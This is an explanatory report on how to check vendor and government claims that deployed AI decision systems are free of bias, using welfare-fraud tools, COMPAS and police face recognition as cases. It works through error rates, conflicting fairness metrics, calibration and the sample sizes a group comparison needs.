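# Checking for bias in deployed AI systems: error rates, vendor documentation and the limits of validation evidence

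## What it means to say that bias is managed

Organisations use AI systems to help decide which benefit claims to investigate, which job applicants to interview, which patients need attention and whose face matches a photograph on a police list. In the everyday sense, such a system is biased if its results are systematically worse for some groups of people than for others, for instance if it makes more mistakes about women or people born abroad. Companies that sell these systems, and public bodies that build their own, commonly say that they have tested for bias and have it under control. This may well be true, but nobody can check it as stated because it combines several separate claims.

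Suppose a city buys a tool that flags benefit applications for investigation. The company that developed the tool is the vendor ("provider" in EU law), and the city, which uses it, is the deployer. The tool gives each application a risk score and flags those above a set value, the threshold, for an investigator to take over. The vendor states in its offer that it has tested the tool for bias.

Amsterdam came close to this. From 2019 the city developed its own tool, Smart Check, so it was both vendor and deployer. In 2023 it tried the tool on real welfare applicants before abandoning it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what a flag can mean for an applicant. Investigators can request bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these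 investigations.

The city's public assurance about Smart Check, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, was "We analysed the bias". The city added that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry contains no error rates, group results or threshold. Such vagueness often starts before testing. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that they documented and validated fairness requirements inconsistently. Their example of an untestable requirement is that a loan system must treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background", which does not tell developers what to measure.

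A vendor may sometimes have little evidence for its assurance that bias is managed. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, had no evidence for its claim of "zero gender or racial bias", and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people rather than the millions of faces it advertised. The company settled, and the final FTC order bars it from making such claims without competent and reliable testing.

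### The claims inside the assurance

To check the vendor's claim that bias is managed, the city needs to know which version of the tool the vendor tested, at what threshold, and on whose cases. It also needs to know which groups the vendor compared, what kind of error it counted, how large a gap between groups it accepted, and what it did about the gaps it found.

A British case has enough published detail to serve as an example. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for an advance on a first payment of Universal Credit, a state benefit. High-risk requests go to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. This assessment is sign-off evidence, meaning the test results, certificates and assessments on which a decision to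 use a system rests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal DWP documents for *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which describes the same model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". The disagreement probably comes more from what each side counts as bias than from different numbers.

The assessment covers requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. In a transparency record of December 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withheld the model's version, its architecture and the description of its development data. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the model now in use is the one the statistics describe, and DWP had announced in the meantime that it would retrain the model. Neither document gives the threshold.

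DWP measured only one characteristic protected by British equality law, which was age. The department would use answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of claimants had given them, and too few of the people the model flagged had done so. It also compared claimants by nationality, reported illness and whether they claimed as a couple, but it warns that none of these can stand in for a protected characteristic. The verdict of minimal concerns therefore extends to race and sex, although the assessment has no figures on either. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal DWP analysis of February 2024 that had found statistically significant disparities for age, disability, marital status and nationality.

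Validation data are the cases someone uses to test a system before approving it. The deployment population is the people and cases the system is then used on. In the invented purchase, the vendor's validation data might be old applications from a different city. DWP did better by analysing live requests from the people it uses the model on. But any test also needs ground truth, a record of the right answer for each case, and DWP uses the staff member's decision for this. If that person wrongly refuses an advance, the statistics count the model's referral as correct. As a partial safeguard, DWP does not show staff the risk scores, and it mixes randomly chosen requests in with the high-risk ones.

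DWP also sets a threshold for the size of the gap between groups. It divides each group's rate by that of the largest group and calls the result notable only if it falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have their request referred, and their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. DWP accepted that this needed action. However, it was satisfied whenever both ratios were above one or both were below one, which is a weak test. Couples were referred 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and their referrals were only 0.24 times as likely to be correct. DWP still scored this as a "good" outcome because both ratios were below one.

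DWP's remedy is to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis. Retraining is a mitigation, meaning a change to data, model, threshold or procedure intended to reduce a gap between groups. DWP had planned the retraining but not yet done it when it published its verdict.

How a department describes its use of AI can determine what evidence it releases. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. That reply could be true even if a model refers requests to staff for a decision on payment. By November the department was testing another model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes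 UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Right and wrong decisions

A tool that either flags a case or leaves it alone can do either one correctly or wrongly, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows the number of each for the first version of Smart Check, per 1,000 applicants in each group. The counts are calculated from percentages that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published after the city ran the newsroom's tests on its own data.

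| | Tool flags the application | Tool does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Application warrants investigation** | True positive: 354 non-Dutch, 209 Dutch | False negative: 243 non-Dutch, 261 Dutch |
| **Application does not warrant it** | False positive: 177 non-Dutch, 137 Dutch | True negative: 226 non-Dutch, 393 Dutch |

The false positive rate is the share of people the tool flags out of those it should not flag. It uses only the bottom row, and is 44% for non-Dutch applicants (177 out of 403) and 26% for Dutch applicants. The false negative rate is the share of people the tool misses out of those it should flag. It uses only the top row, and is 41% for non-Dutch applicants and 56% for Dutch applicants. Precision is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged. It uses the left-hand column, and is 67% for non-Dutch applicants and 60% for Dutch applicants.

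All of these figures describe one model at one threshold, 0.56. Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones (44% against 26%). Yet flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct. A vendor could truthfully report the second fact and leave out the first. Because such measures can conflict, a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. The city chose a different measure, false positives as a share of everyone in the group. This gives 18% and 14%, which makes the gap look much smaller, although the wrongly flagged people are the same.

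The DWP compared how often the model flags each group and how precise the flags are, but gave no false positive rates. The two ratios for claimants aged 55 to 65 still allow a rough inference. If the model flags this group 2.80 times as often as the comparison group, and its flags are less often correct, then the share of the group flagged but not refused must be more than 2.80 times as high.

### Matching faces against a watchlist

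Live face recognition has its own versions of these rates. A camera records passing faces, and the software compares each one with every face on a watchlist, a list of people the police want to find. Comparing one passing face with the whole list counts as one search. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and if a score exceeds the threshold, the system reports a match for an officer to check. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people on the list that find the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not on the list that return any match. A longer list means more chances of a false match. In the simple case where these chances do not vary between groups, *implications for 1N*, from the US standards institute NIST, calculates FPIR by multiplying the false match rate of a single comparison by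 the number of people on the list. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a list of 10,000 people gives a false match in about one search in a hundred.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how much the threshold matters. It evaluates software that British police use to search a database for an unknown face in a still image. This use differs from live cameras, but the same two rates apply. At a threshold of 0.9, the testers found no false positives in any group. At 0.8, the FPIR was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people. A claim that the software shows "no difference in false matches" would therefore be accurate at 0.9 but badly wrong at 0.8. Even at 0.9, the TPIR differed between groups, at 98% for Asian, 91% for white and 87% for Black subjects.

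### Three things called bias

So far bias has mostly meant unequal error rates, where the tool is wrong more often, or in a more harmful way, about one group than about another. An overall average can hide this. Statement 6 of an Australian government standard for AI requires agencies to manage bias in the systems they use. The guidance gives the example of a cancer detector whose 90% overall accuracy conceals poor results for a minority. Under the same guidance, agencies that buy a finished product should also make sure its outcomes are fair in the setting where they will use it.

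People also use "bias" to mean unequal selection rates. Smart Check's first version flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Anyone can establish this difference by counting flags, without knowing which were right, but people disagree about whether it is unfair. DWP argues that fraud risk is not spread evenly over all types of claim, so some difference is to be expected. On the other hand, a flag burdens the person even when the investigator finds nothing. How much weight this deserves depends on the size of the burden, which varies greatly. When DWP's model flags an honest claimant whom staff then approve, the median delay is one day, while in Amsterdam a flag could lead to a home visit.

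Bias is hardest to detect when the target a model is trained to predict is unfair. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had applied it too readily to migrants, a model could learn to do the same and still score well, even with equal error rates across groups, because the test would compare its output with the same caseworkers' judgements. Some critics also objected to the tool's aim. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, called the tool disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance and do not apply. Error rates and vendor bias tests cannot settle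 objections to a tool's aim.

Amsterdam tested its tool and corrected the gap it found between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the live pilot, the corrected tool wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, roughly the reverse of what the first version had done. One possible cause is distribution shift, a difference between the validation data and the deployment population that can change performance. Whatever the cause, the result of an honest test did not hold for the people who then applied. A deployer told that bias is managed therefore has to ask what evidence would show that the claim holds for its own use and the people affected.

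## Measuring error rates by group

Checking a claim that a system treats groups equally requires measuring its performance separately for each group, which specialists call a disaggregated evaluation. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to choose what to count beforehand and to work out what a gap means afterwards.

### From a decision to a table of rates

The evaluator first specifies which decision is being tested. If staff review every flag, the tool's flags and the final decisions need separate error rates. The test should use the threshold that the deployer will use. Thresholds were one point of dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica counted every score above 4 as high risk and reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Some critics thought 7 was a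 better cut-off. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tested the whole range of cut-offs and found significant gaps in error rates at both 4 and 7.

The evaluator then chooses the groups, including combinations such as women of a particular ethnicity. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed published results for five face recognition algorithms. One algorithm missed Indian women and Indian men almost equally often (4.0% and 3.9%), but it missed 18.4% of Asian women and 5.6% of Asian men. A single rate for each sex would obscure this difference between ethnicities. But dividing people into more groups leaves fewer in each, so each rate needs a margin of error.

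Suppose a tool screens two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 200 people should be flagged, and in group B, 100 should be. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people it should and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Rightly left alone | 720 | 810 |
| False negative rate (missed ÷ all who should be flagged) | 20% | 20% |
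| False positive rate (wrongly flagged ÷ all who should not be) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision (rightly flagged ÷ all flagged) | 67% | 47% |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 89% |

A vendor could truthfully report that this tool has equal error rates and nearly equal accuracy in both groups, yet more than half of the flags in group B are wrong, compared with a third in group A. This is because group B has fewer people who should be flagged and more whom the tool can flag by mistake. The tool also flags different shares of the two groups, but that alone is weak evidence of bias. The course text *Group Fairness Metrics* points out that even a perfect tool flags unequal shares when the groups differ in how many people should be flagged, and here it would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

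### Differences and ratios

An evaluator can express a gap as the difference between two rates or as their ratio. In the example, precision differs by 20 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.4, and either figure gives a fair impression. But when errors are rare, the two figures can give opposite impressions. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, use the example of false positive rates of 2% for Black people and 1% for white people. The difference of one percentage point sounds negligible, but an innocent Black person is twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent white person.

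Yeh and colleagues measure the relative gap as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. This equals the difference divided by the larger rate, so the relative gap is never smaller than the difference and can be large even when the difference is small. They recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences, and advise anyone who uses differences to report ratios too. They asked five research teams why they had used differences, and all five said that earlier papers had done so.

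Ratios can mislead too. In the data that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues reanalysed, one algorithm missed 23.3% of white women and 13.8% of white men, while another missed 4.2% and 1.2%. Of the five algorithms, the first had the largest difference between the two groups but the smallest ratio (1.7), and the second had the smallest difference but the largest ratio (3.5). A buyer who looked only at ratios would choose the first, even though it misses both women and men far more often.

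Ratios also become unstable as errors approach zero. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) simulates a screening system on census records, flagging a person when enough attributes match. With a threshold of three matches, the false alert rate was 69.6% for Asian and Pacific Islander men and 16.9% for Black women. With a threshold of seven, the rates were 7.7% and 0.1%. Raising the threshold cut the difference from 53 percentage points to 8, which a vendor could describe as nearly closing the gap, but it increased the ratio from 4 to 107. The group sizes imply that the system flagged only one of 1,399 Black women at the higher threshold. If it had flagged two, the ratio would have been about 54.

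When there are more than two groups, evaluators often compare the highest error rate with the lowest, so one very low rate can largely determine the result. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) therefore also divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, a measure less affected by a single very low rate.

The ratio also depends on whether it compares success rates or failure rates. In the British police test described earlier, the success rates for Asian and Black subjects (98% and 87%) differ by a factor of 1.1, but the miss rates (2% and 13%) differ by a factor of 6.5. The safest report gives the rates, followed by both kinds of gap.

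### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The share of a group that should be flagged is its base rate. In the worked example the base rates are 20% and 10%, and the tool has equal error rates but unequal precision. Better engineering could not make all three equal, short of a tool with no false positives at all. The reason is an identity that Chouldechova gives, which holds for any tool that flags people:

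false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

A tool's false positive rate can be calculated from its precision, its false negative rate, and the numbers of people who should and should not be flagged. The number of people rightly flagged is the number who should be flagged times the share the tool catches, which is one minus the false negative rate. Precision determines how many wrong flags there are for each right one. At a precision of 67%, for instance, there is about one wrong flag for every two right ones. Multiplying the number of right flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the number of people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate.

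Suppose the vendor makes precision 67% in both groups and the tool still misses 20% of the people it should flag in each. The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%, for group A and 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4.4%, for group B. People in group A who should not be flagged are then more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If precision is equal and base rates differ, the two error rates cannot both be equal across groups, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone.

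This explains much of the argument about COMPAS. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that high-risk scores were correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true, because in the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, and this difference made unequal error rates unavoidable when precision was equal.

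The vendor can still choose which measure differs between groups. Chouldechova calculated that equalising false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend, a large loss of accuracy. Letting precision differ may be the better choice in some cases.

### Calibration by group

Many tools produce a score that staff read as a probability. Such a score is calibrated by group if, in each group, about 70% of people who score 0.7 turn out to be cases that should be flagged, and likewise for other scores. Without this calibration, staff would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently according to their group.

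Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration conflicts with two other reasonable requirements. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who should be flagged, and also among people who should not be flagged. These requirements are the equivalent, for scores, of equal false negative and false positive rates.

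Their proof is short. Call the two averages y, for people who should be flagged, and x, for people who should not. In a calibrated group with base rate p, the average score of the whole group is also p. Therefore

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p).

If both groups have the same x and y, the left side is the same for both, so the right side can't match it for both groups when their base rates differ. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the division is undefined and the score predicts perfectly. So all three demands can hold only with equal base rates or perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the demands requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, extends the result to further measures, including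 the share of each group flagged, under some assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example with a calibrated score and two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. The identity above gives the precision in the last column.

| | Group A, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
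| False positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| False negative rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Precision | 73.1% | 68.5% | about 54% |

At a common threshold, both error rates differ widely between the groups. Lowering the threshold for group B nearly equalises them, but almost half of the flags in that group are then wrong. Precision is not quite equal even at the common threshold, because calibration does not determine how many people in each group score far above it.

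Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. If both groups had the same base rate and everyone received that rate as their score, the score would be calibrated, but staff would learn nothing about individuals from it.

### Choosing a measure by the harm

The measures conflict, so somebody has to decide which matter most for the use in question. A sensible way to decide is to ask whom each error affects and how.

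In a fraud check, a false positive harms an honest person, who faces an investigation or a delayed payment, while the public bears most of the cost of a missed fraud. The false positive rate is therefore the first thing to compare. At the common threshold in the table above, the tool flags 27% of group A's honest members and 9% of group B's, so group A is worse off. Precision also matters, since it shows how often the people flagged for investigation are honest. The pattern is similar in police face recognition, where *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) connects false positives with wrongful identification and false negatives with less effective investigations.

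In medical triage, a flag usually helps the patient by bringing treatment sooner. The false negative rate matters most because the patients the tool misses are the ones harmed. With the same score and threshold, group B is now worse off, since the tool misses 53% of sick patients in group B and 28% in group A. A false alarm does less harm, but it can lead to an unnecessary test or a longer wait for someone else.

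Suppose a hiring tool flags applicants for interview. A false negative denies a qualified applicant an interview, while a false positive mainly harms the employer, who interviews someone unsuitable. Group B is again worse off. But flagged applicants from group B are also slightly less likely to be qualified (68.5% against 73.1% for group A), and an employer who checked only that figure might conclude that the tool favours group B. The forum post *appearing unfair in the wrong direction* explains the pattern. A tool built purely for accuracy will rate strong candidates lower if they come from a group that has fewer of them. Removing the group label may not help, because the tool can often infer the group from other information.

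When both errors do serious harm, an evaluator can weight and combine them. For criminal risk scores, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive. Such weights depend on whose harm is counted, and a defendant would probably choose different ones. A combined figure also doesn't show which errors a group suffers. In *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), an algorithm's predictions had the highest expected benefit for Black and Hispanic people. This came from few false positives for Hispanic people, but more from few false negatives for Black people.

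Reporting differences in error rates alongside ratios also lets readers calculate how much more harm one group suffers on average, which they can't do from the ratios alone. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate is that penalty times the difference in false positive rates. For example, if the label adds 12 months and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, the average extra penalty is 2.4 months.

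### What the best possible model would show

A vendor may respond to a gap in error rates between groups by pointing to different base rates. This is sometimes a good answer, but a tiny difference in base rates can produce a large gap that it hardly justifies. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) describes a hypothetical case where everyone in one group has a risk just above 50% and everyone in the other has a risk just below it. With a threshold of 50%, the false positive rates are 100% and 0%.

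In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine how the best possible model would perform across groups. This model gives each person the exact probability of the outcome given the recorded information. They use causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show what influences what, to represent several ways in which groups can differ. In each case, even the best possible model may perform unequally across groups on at least one measure.

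Suppose a model predicts a disease from age, and people of the same age have the same risk in two groups. If one group is mostly young people at very low risk and the other is mostly middle-aged people whose risk is close to 50%, the model will make more mistakes in the older group, even though it gives people of the same age the same prediction. Forcing equal performance could mean making predictions worse for the younger group.

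The table lists four ways groups can differ. For each, it gives the comparison that should make the gap disappear if the model is the best possible. The disease examples are illustrations.

| Difference between groups | Example | Compare people with the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group is older, but risk at each age is the same | Recorded features |
| Outcome shift | Ages are the same, but an unrecorded cause raises one group's risk | Score, if the model uses group membership |
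| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same | Outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | Score, if the model uses group membership |

The most common fairness test compares false positive and false negative rates across groups, which means comparing people with the same outcome. The best model can be expected to pass this test only under label shift, and only if it ignores group membership. The tool in the first worked example meets both conditions. Giving it group membership as an extra input should improve its predictions, but its error rates would then generally differ between groups.

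Pfohl and colleagues test an explanation for a performance gap by reweighting the whole population to resemble one group. If they suspect age is the cause, they give more weight to people of the ages common in that group, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. If the gap disappears, age accounts for it.

They tried this on simulated data and on Californian census records. The results on simulated data generally matched the theory. In one census task, models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and recorded features such as education and occupation explained much of the gap in performance between ethnic groups. In the other, models predicted enrolment in public health insurance, and the features generally did not explain the gaps. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

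However, the gap can also disappear for a very poor model. Under covariate shift, a poor model that ignores group membership can pass the same check because it is equally bad for similar people in every group. The method also cannot distinguish between a gap that comes from the population and one that comes from another source, such as too little training data on a minority. In the income task, scores were miscalibrated for a small group that combined Native American and Pacific Islander people. Using a separate model for each group corrected this, but adding race as an input did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may be the reason.

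### When the test data leave people out

All of this assumes that the test data represent the people concerned. If they do not, the consequences depend on why people are missing. If inclusion depends only on recorded features or group, the best model that uses both features and group stays calibrated for the full population. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, that model's scores will be wrong, but in the same way for each group. Pfohl and colleagues show that neither guarantee holds when inclusion depends on the outcome together with group or features.

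One simulation kept 80% of people without the outcome, but only half of those with it in one group and a quarter in the other. As expected from the theory, scores that fitted the remaining data no longer indicated the same likelihood of the outcome for both groups in the full population.

In the first worked example, suppose half of the 100 people in group B who should be flagged never enter the test data. The tool's false negative rate is still 20% and its false positive rate 10%, but its precision appears to be 31% instead of 47%. Fraud data are prone to such problems because the right answer is usually known only for cases that someone chose to investigate. An evaluator cannot detect this from the test data alone and needs to know how cases came to be included.

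### Making a comparison interpretable

Measuring groups separately is still useful. Without the raw rates, nobody would know there was a gap to explain, and a wrongly flagged person suffers the same harm whatever caused the gap. Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons alongside the ordinary ones. Their argument applies only where accurate prediction for every group serves fairness. Accurate prediction does not serve fairness if the recorded outcome is itself unfair, as Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" label may have been.

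Controlling for other factors can reverse a conclusion about bias. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* describes university admissions data that seemed to show bias against women overall. When the data were split by department, only four of the 85 departments showed such bias, and the general tendency favoured women. In the COMPAS data, controls explained only part of the difference between Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

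Choosing controls takes judgement, because a control can hide the unfairness an evaluator is looking for. Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness* warns that arrests are a distorted measure of crime if the police watch some groups more closely than others. Controlling for prior arrests could then make a gap look justified when it partly reflects past policing. An evaluator should therefore publish the unadjusted gap first, then the adjusted one, and give a reason for each control.

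People also seem to care why a system performs differently across groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary cancer detection system. When participants had no information about differences between racial groups, they preferred equal accuracy. When they learned that models trained separately on each group performed differently, they often judged it fairer to keep the difference, but less so if it seemed to come from unbalanced data collection. The participants came largely from a university and data science networks, so patients might answer differently.

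## How much data a group comparison needs

An error rate measured on a sample usually differs from the rate in the whole population because of who happened to be sampled. The smaller the group, the larger this chance difference can be. Evaluators who compare percentages without accounting for it get false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

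### Margins of error

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For an error rate p measured on n people, it is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, the tool should have flagged 200 people in Group A and 100 in Group B, and it missed 20% of them in each group. Those counts give intervals of 14.5% to 25.5% for Group A and 12% to 28% for Group B.

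The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here it is 4.9 percentage points, so the interval for the gap runs from about −10 to +10 points. A vendor who reported equal false negative rates would be right about the sample, but the true rates could differ by almost 10 points in either direction.

The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. The "rule of three" can be used instead. After zero errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3 ÷ n, so a tool that makes no errors on 100 people could still have an error rate of about 3%. The rule works because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 ÷ n.

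Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that live face recognition in Essex scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. If the scans were independent, the true false-match rate is probably below 1 in 118,000. That is impressive for the crowd as a whole, but the result is much weaker evidence about a small group. If 2% of those faces belonged to Black women, we could conclude only that the rate for them is probably below about 1 in 2,350.

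### Finding a five-point gap

Before collecting data, an evaluator should work out the power of the test, which is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. A common target is 80%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the usual fairness measures. With equal numbers in two groups, the number needed in each is

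n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of declaring a gap when there is none, and the 0.84 gives 80% power.

For false negative rates, n counts only people who should be flagged, since nobody else can be missed. If only a small share of people should be flagged, the total sample has to be far larger than n. The table shows how much data is needed to detect a gap of 5 points.

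| True false negative rates | People who should be flagged, per group | Everyone, per group, if 10% should be flagged | Everyone, per group, if 3% should be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 432 | about 4,300 | about 14,400 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | about 6,800 | about 22,800 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,091 | about 10,900 | about 36,400 |

The last column uses the share of applications that Amsterdam's Participation Council considered fraudulent. A test with 200 relevant people in one group and 100 in the other would detect a true difference between rates of 20% and 25% only about one time in six.

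Smaller gaps take much larger samples to detect. Detecting a difference between 20% and 22.5% takes about 4,200 relevant people per group, nearly four times as many as for a 5-point gap. An auditor may also want to show that the gap exceeds some tolerated amount. The formula that Singh and colleagues give subtracts the tolerated gap from the true gap before squaring the result. If the law tolerated 3 points and the true gap were 5, the auditor would have to detect the remaining 2 points, which takes about 6,800 people per group.

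False positive rates usually need a smaller total sample because most people should not be flagged. The sample needed for precision depends on how many people the tool flags. The same sample can therefore be large enough for one measure and far too small for another.

### Ten walks are not ten people

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how these limits affect a careful test. It used footage from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The police had recruited 401 people, some from agencies for actors and extras and some from the Police Cadets, to walk past the cameras. Each did so about ten times, for a total of 3,988 walks. Dividing the three main ethnic groups by sex gives six groups, the smallest with 45 people (Asian men) and the largest with 86 (white men).

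The laboratory compared the footage with a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody images, roughly 30,000 from each of those six combinations. To measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR), it added the participants' photographs to the watchlist. To measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), it left them out, so any match was an error.

An evaluator learns less from ten walks by one person than from one walk by each of ten people, because software that misses someone once is likely to miss them again. Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022) show how to adjust for this in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between one person's attempts is ρ, the squared standard error equals its value for independent attempts multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

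At a threshold of 55, the overall TPIR was 89.3%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.26 between walks by the same person, so the 3,988 walks held about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of walks by the same 401 people would hold only as much information as about 1,500 independent ones. In simulations by Schuckers and colleagues, the number of people affected the margin of error more than anything else they varied. To account for repeated walks, the laboratory calculated a rate for each participant and then compared the groups' averages.

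Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023) later simulated a test with almost the same design as the laboratory's in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*. The simulation had 400 people making ten attempts each, with an overall miss rate of 2.5% and a correlation of 0.2. When they divided the people into six groups, a group's miss rate had to reach about 6% before it stood out from the average. Software could therefore miss one group twice as often as everyone else without the test detecting it.

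### What a non-significant result leaves open

A significance test assumes that the groups perform equally. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if that assumption is true. The laboratory used the conventional cutoff, calling a difference statistically significant when the p-value was below 0.05. It found no significant differences in TPIR or FPIR at thresholds of 55 and 60, and on that basis judged the system equitable.

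The false alerts show how little data lay behind this verdict. All rates in the table are for the full watchlist of 180,000.

| | Threshold 45 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 | Threshold 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 48 | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| People who set them off | 27 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| FPIR, Black women | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0% |
| FPIR, Black men | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0% |
| FPIR, Asian women | 0.75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
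| FPIR, Asian men | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.22% | 0% |
| FPIR, white people | 0.12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences were significant. At 55, the seven alerts came from one Black woman, one Black man and one Asian man, and the percentages imply that the woman accounted for five of them. The laboratory says seven alerts are too few for the variation to be significant. Raising the threshold reduced false alerts for everyone, but data from three people are not enough to tell whether it also removed the disparity.

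The intervals are therefore wide. One of 60 Black women set off a false alert at 55, so the share of Black women who would do so in ten walks could be anywhere from almost zero to 9%. None of the 168 white participants did. If each person counts as one trial, the upper bound for white people is 1.8% by the rule of three. These results are compatible both with equal rates and with a rate for Black women many times higher than for white people.

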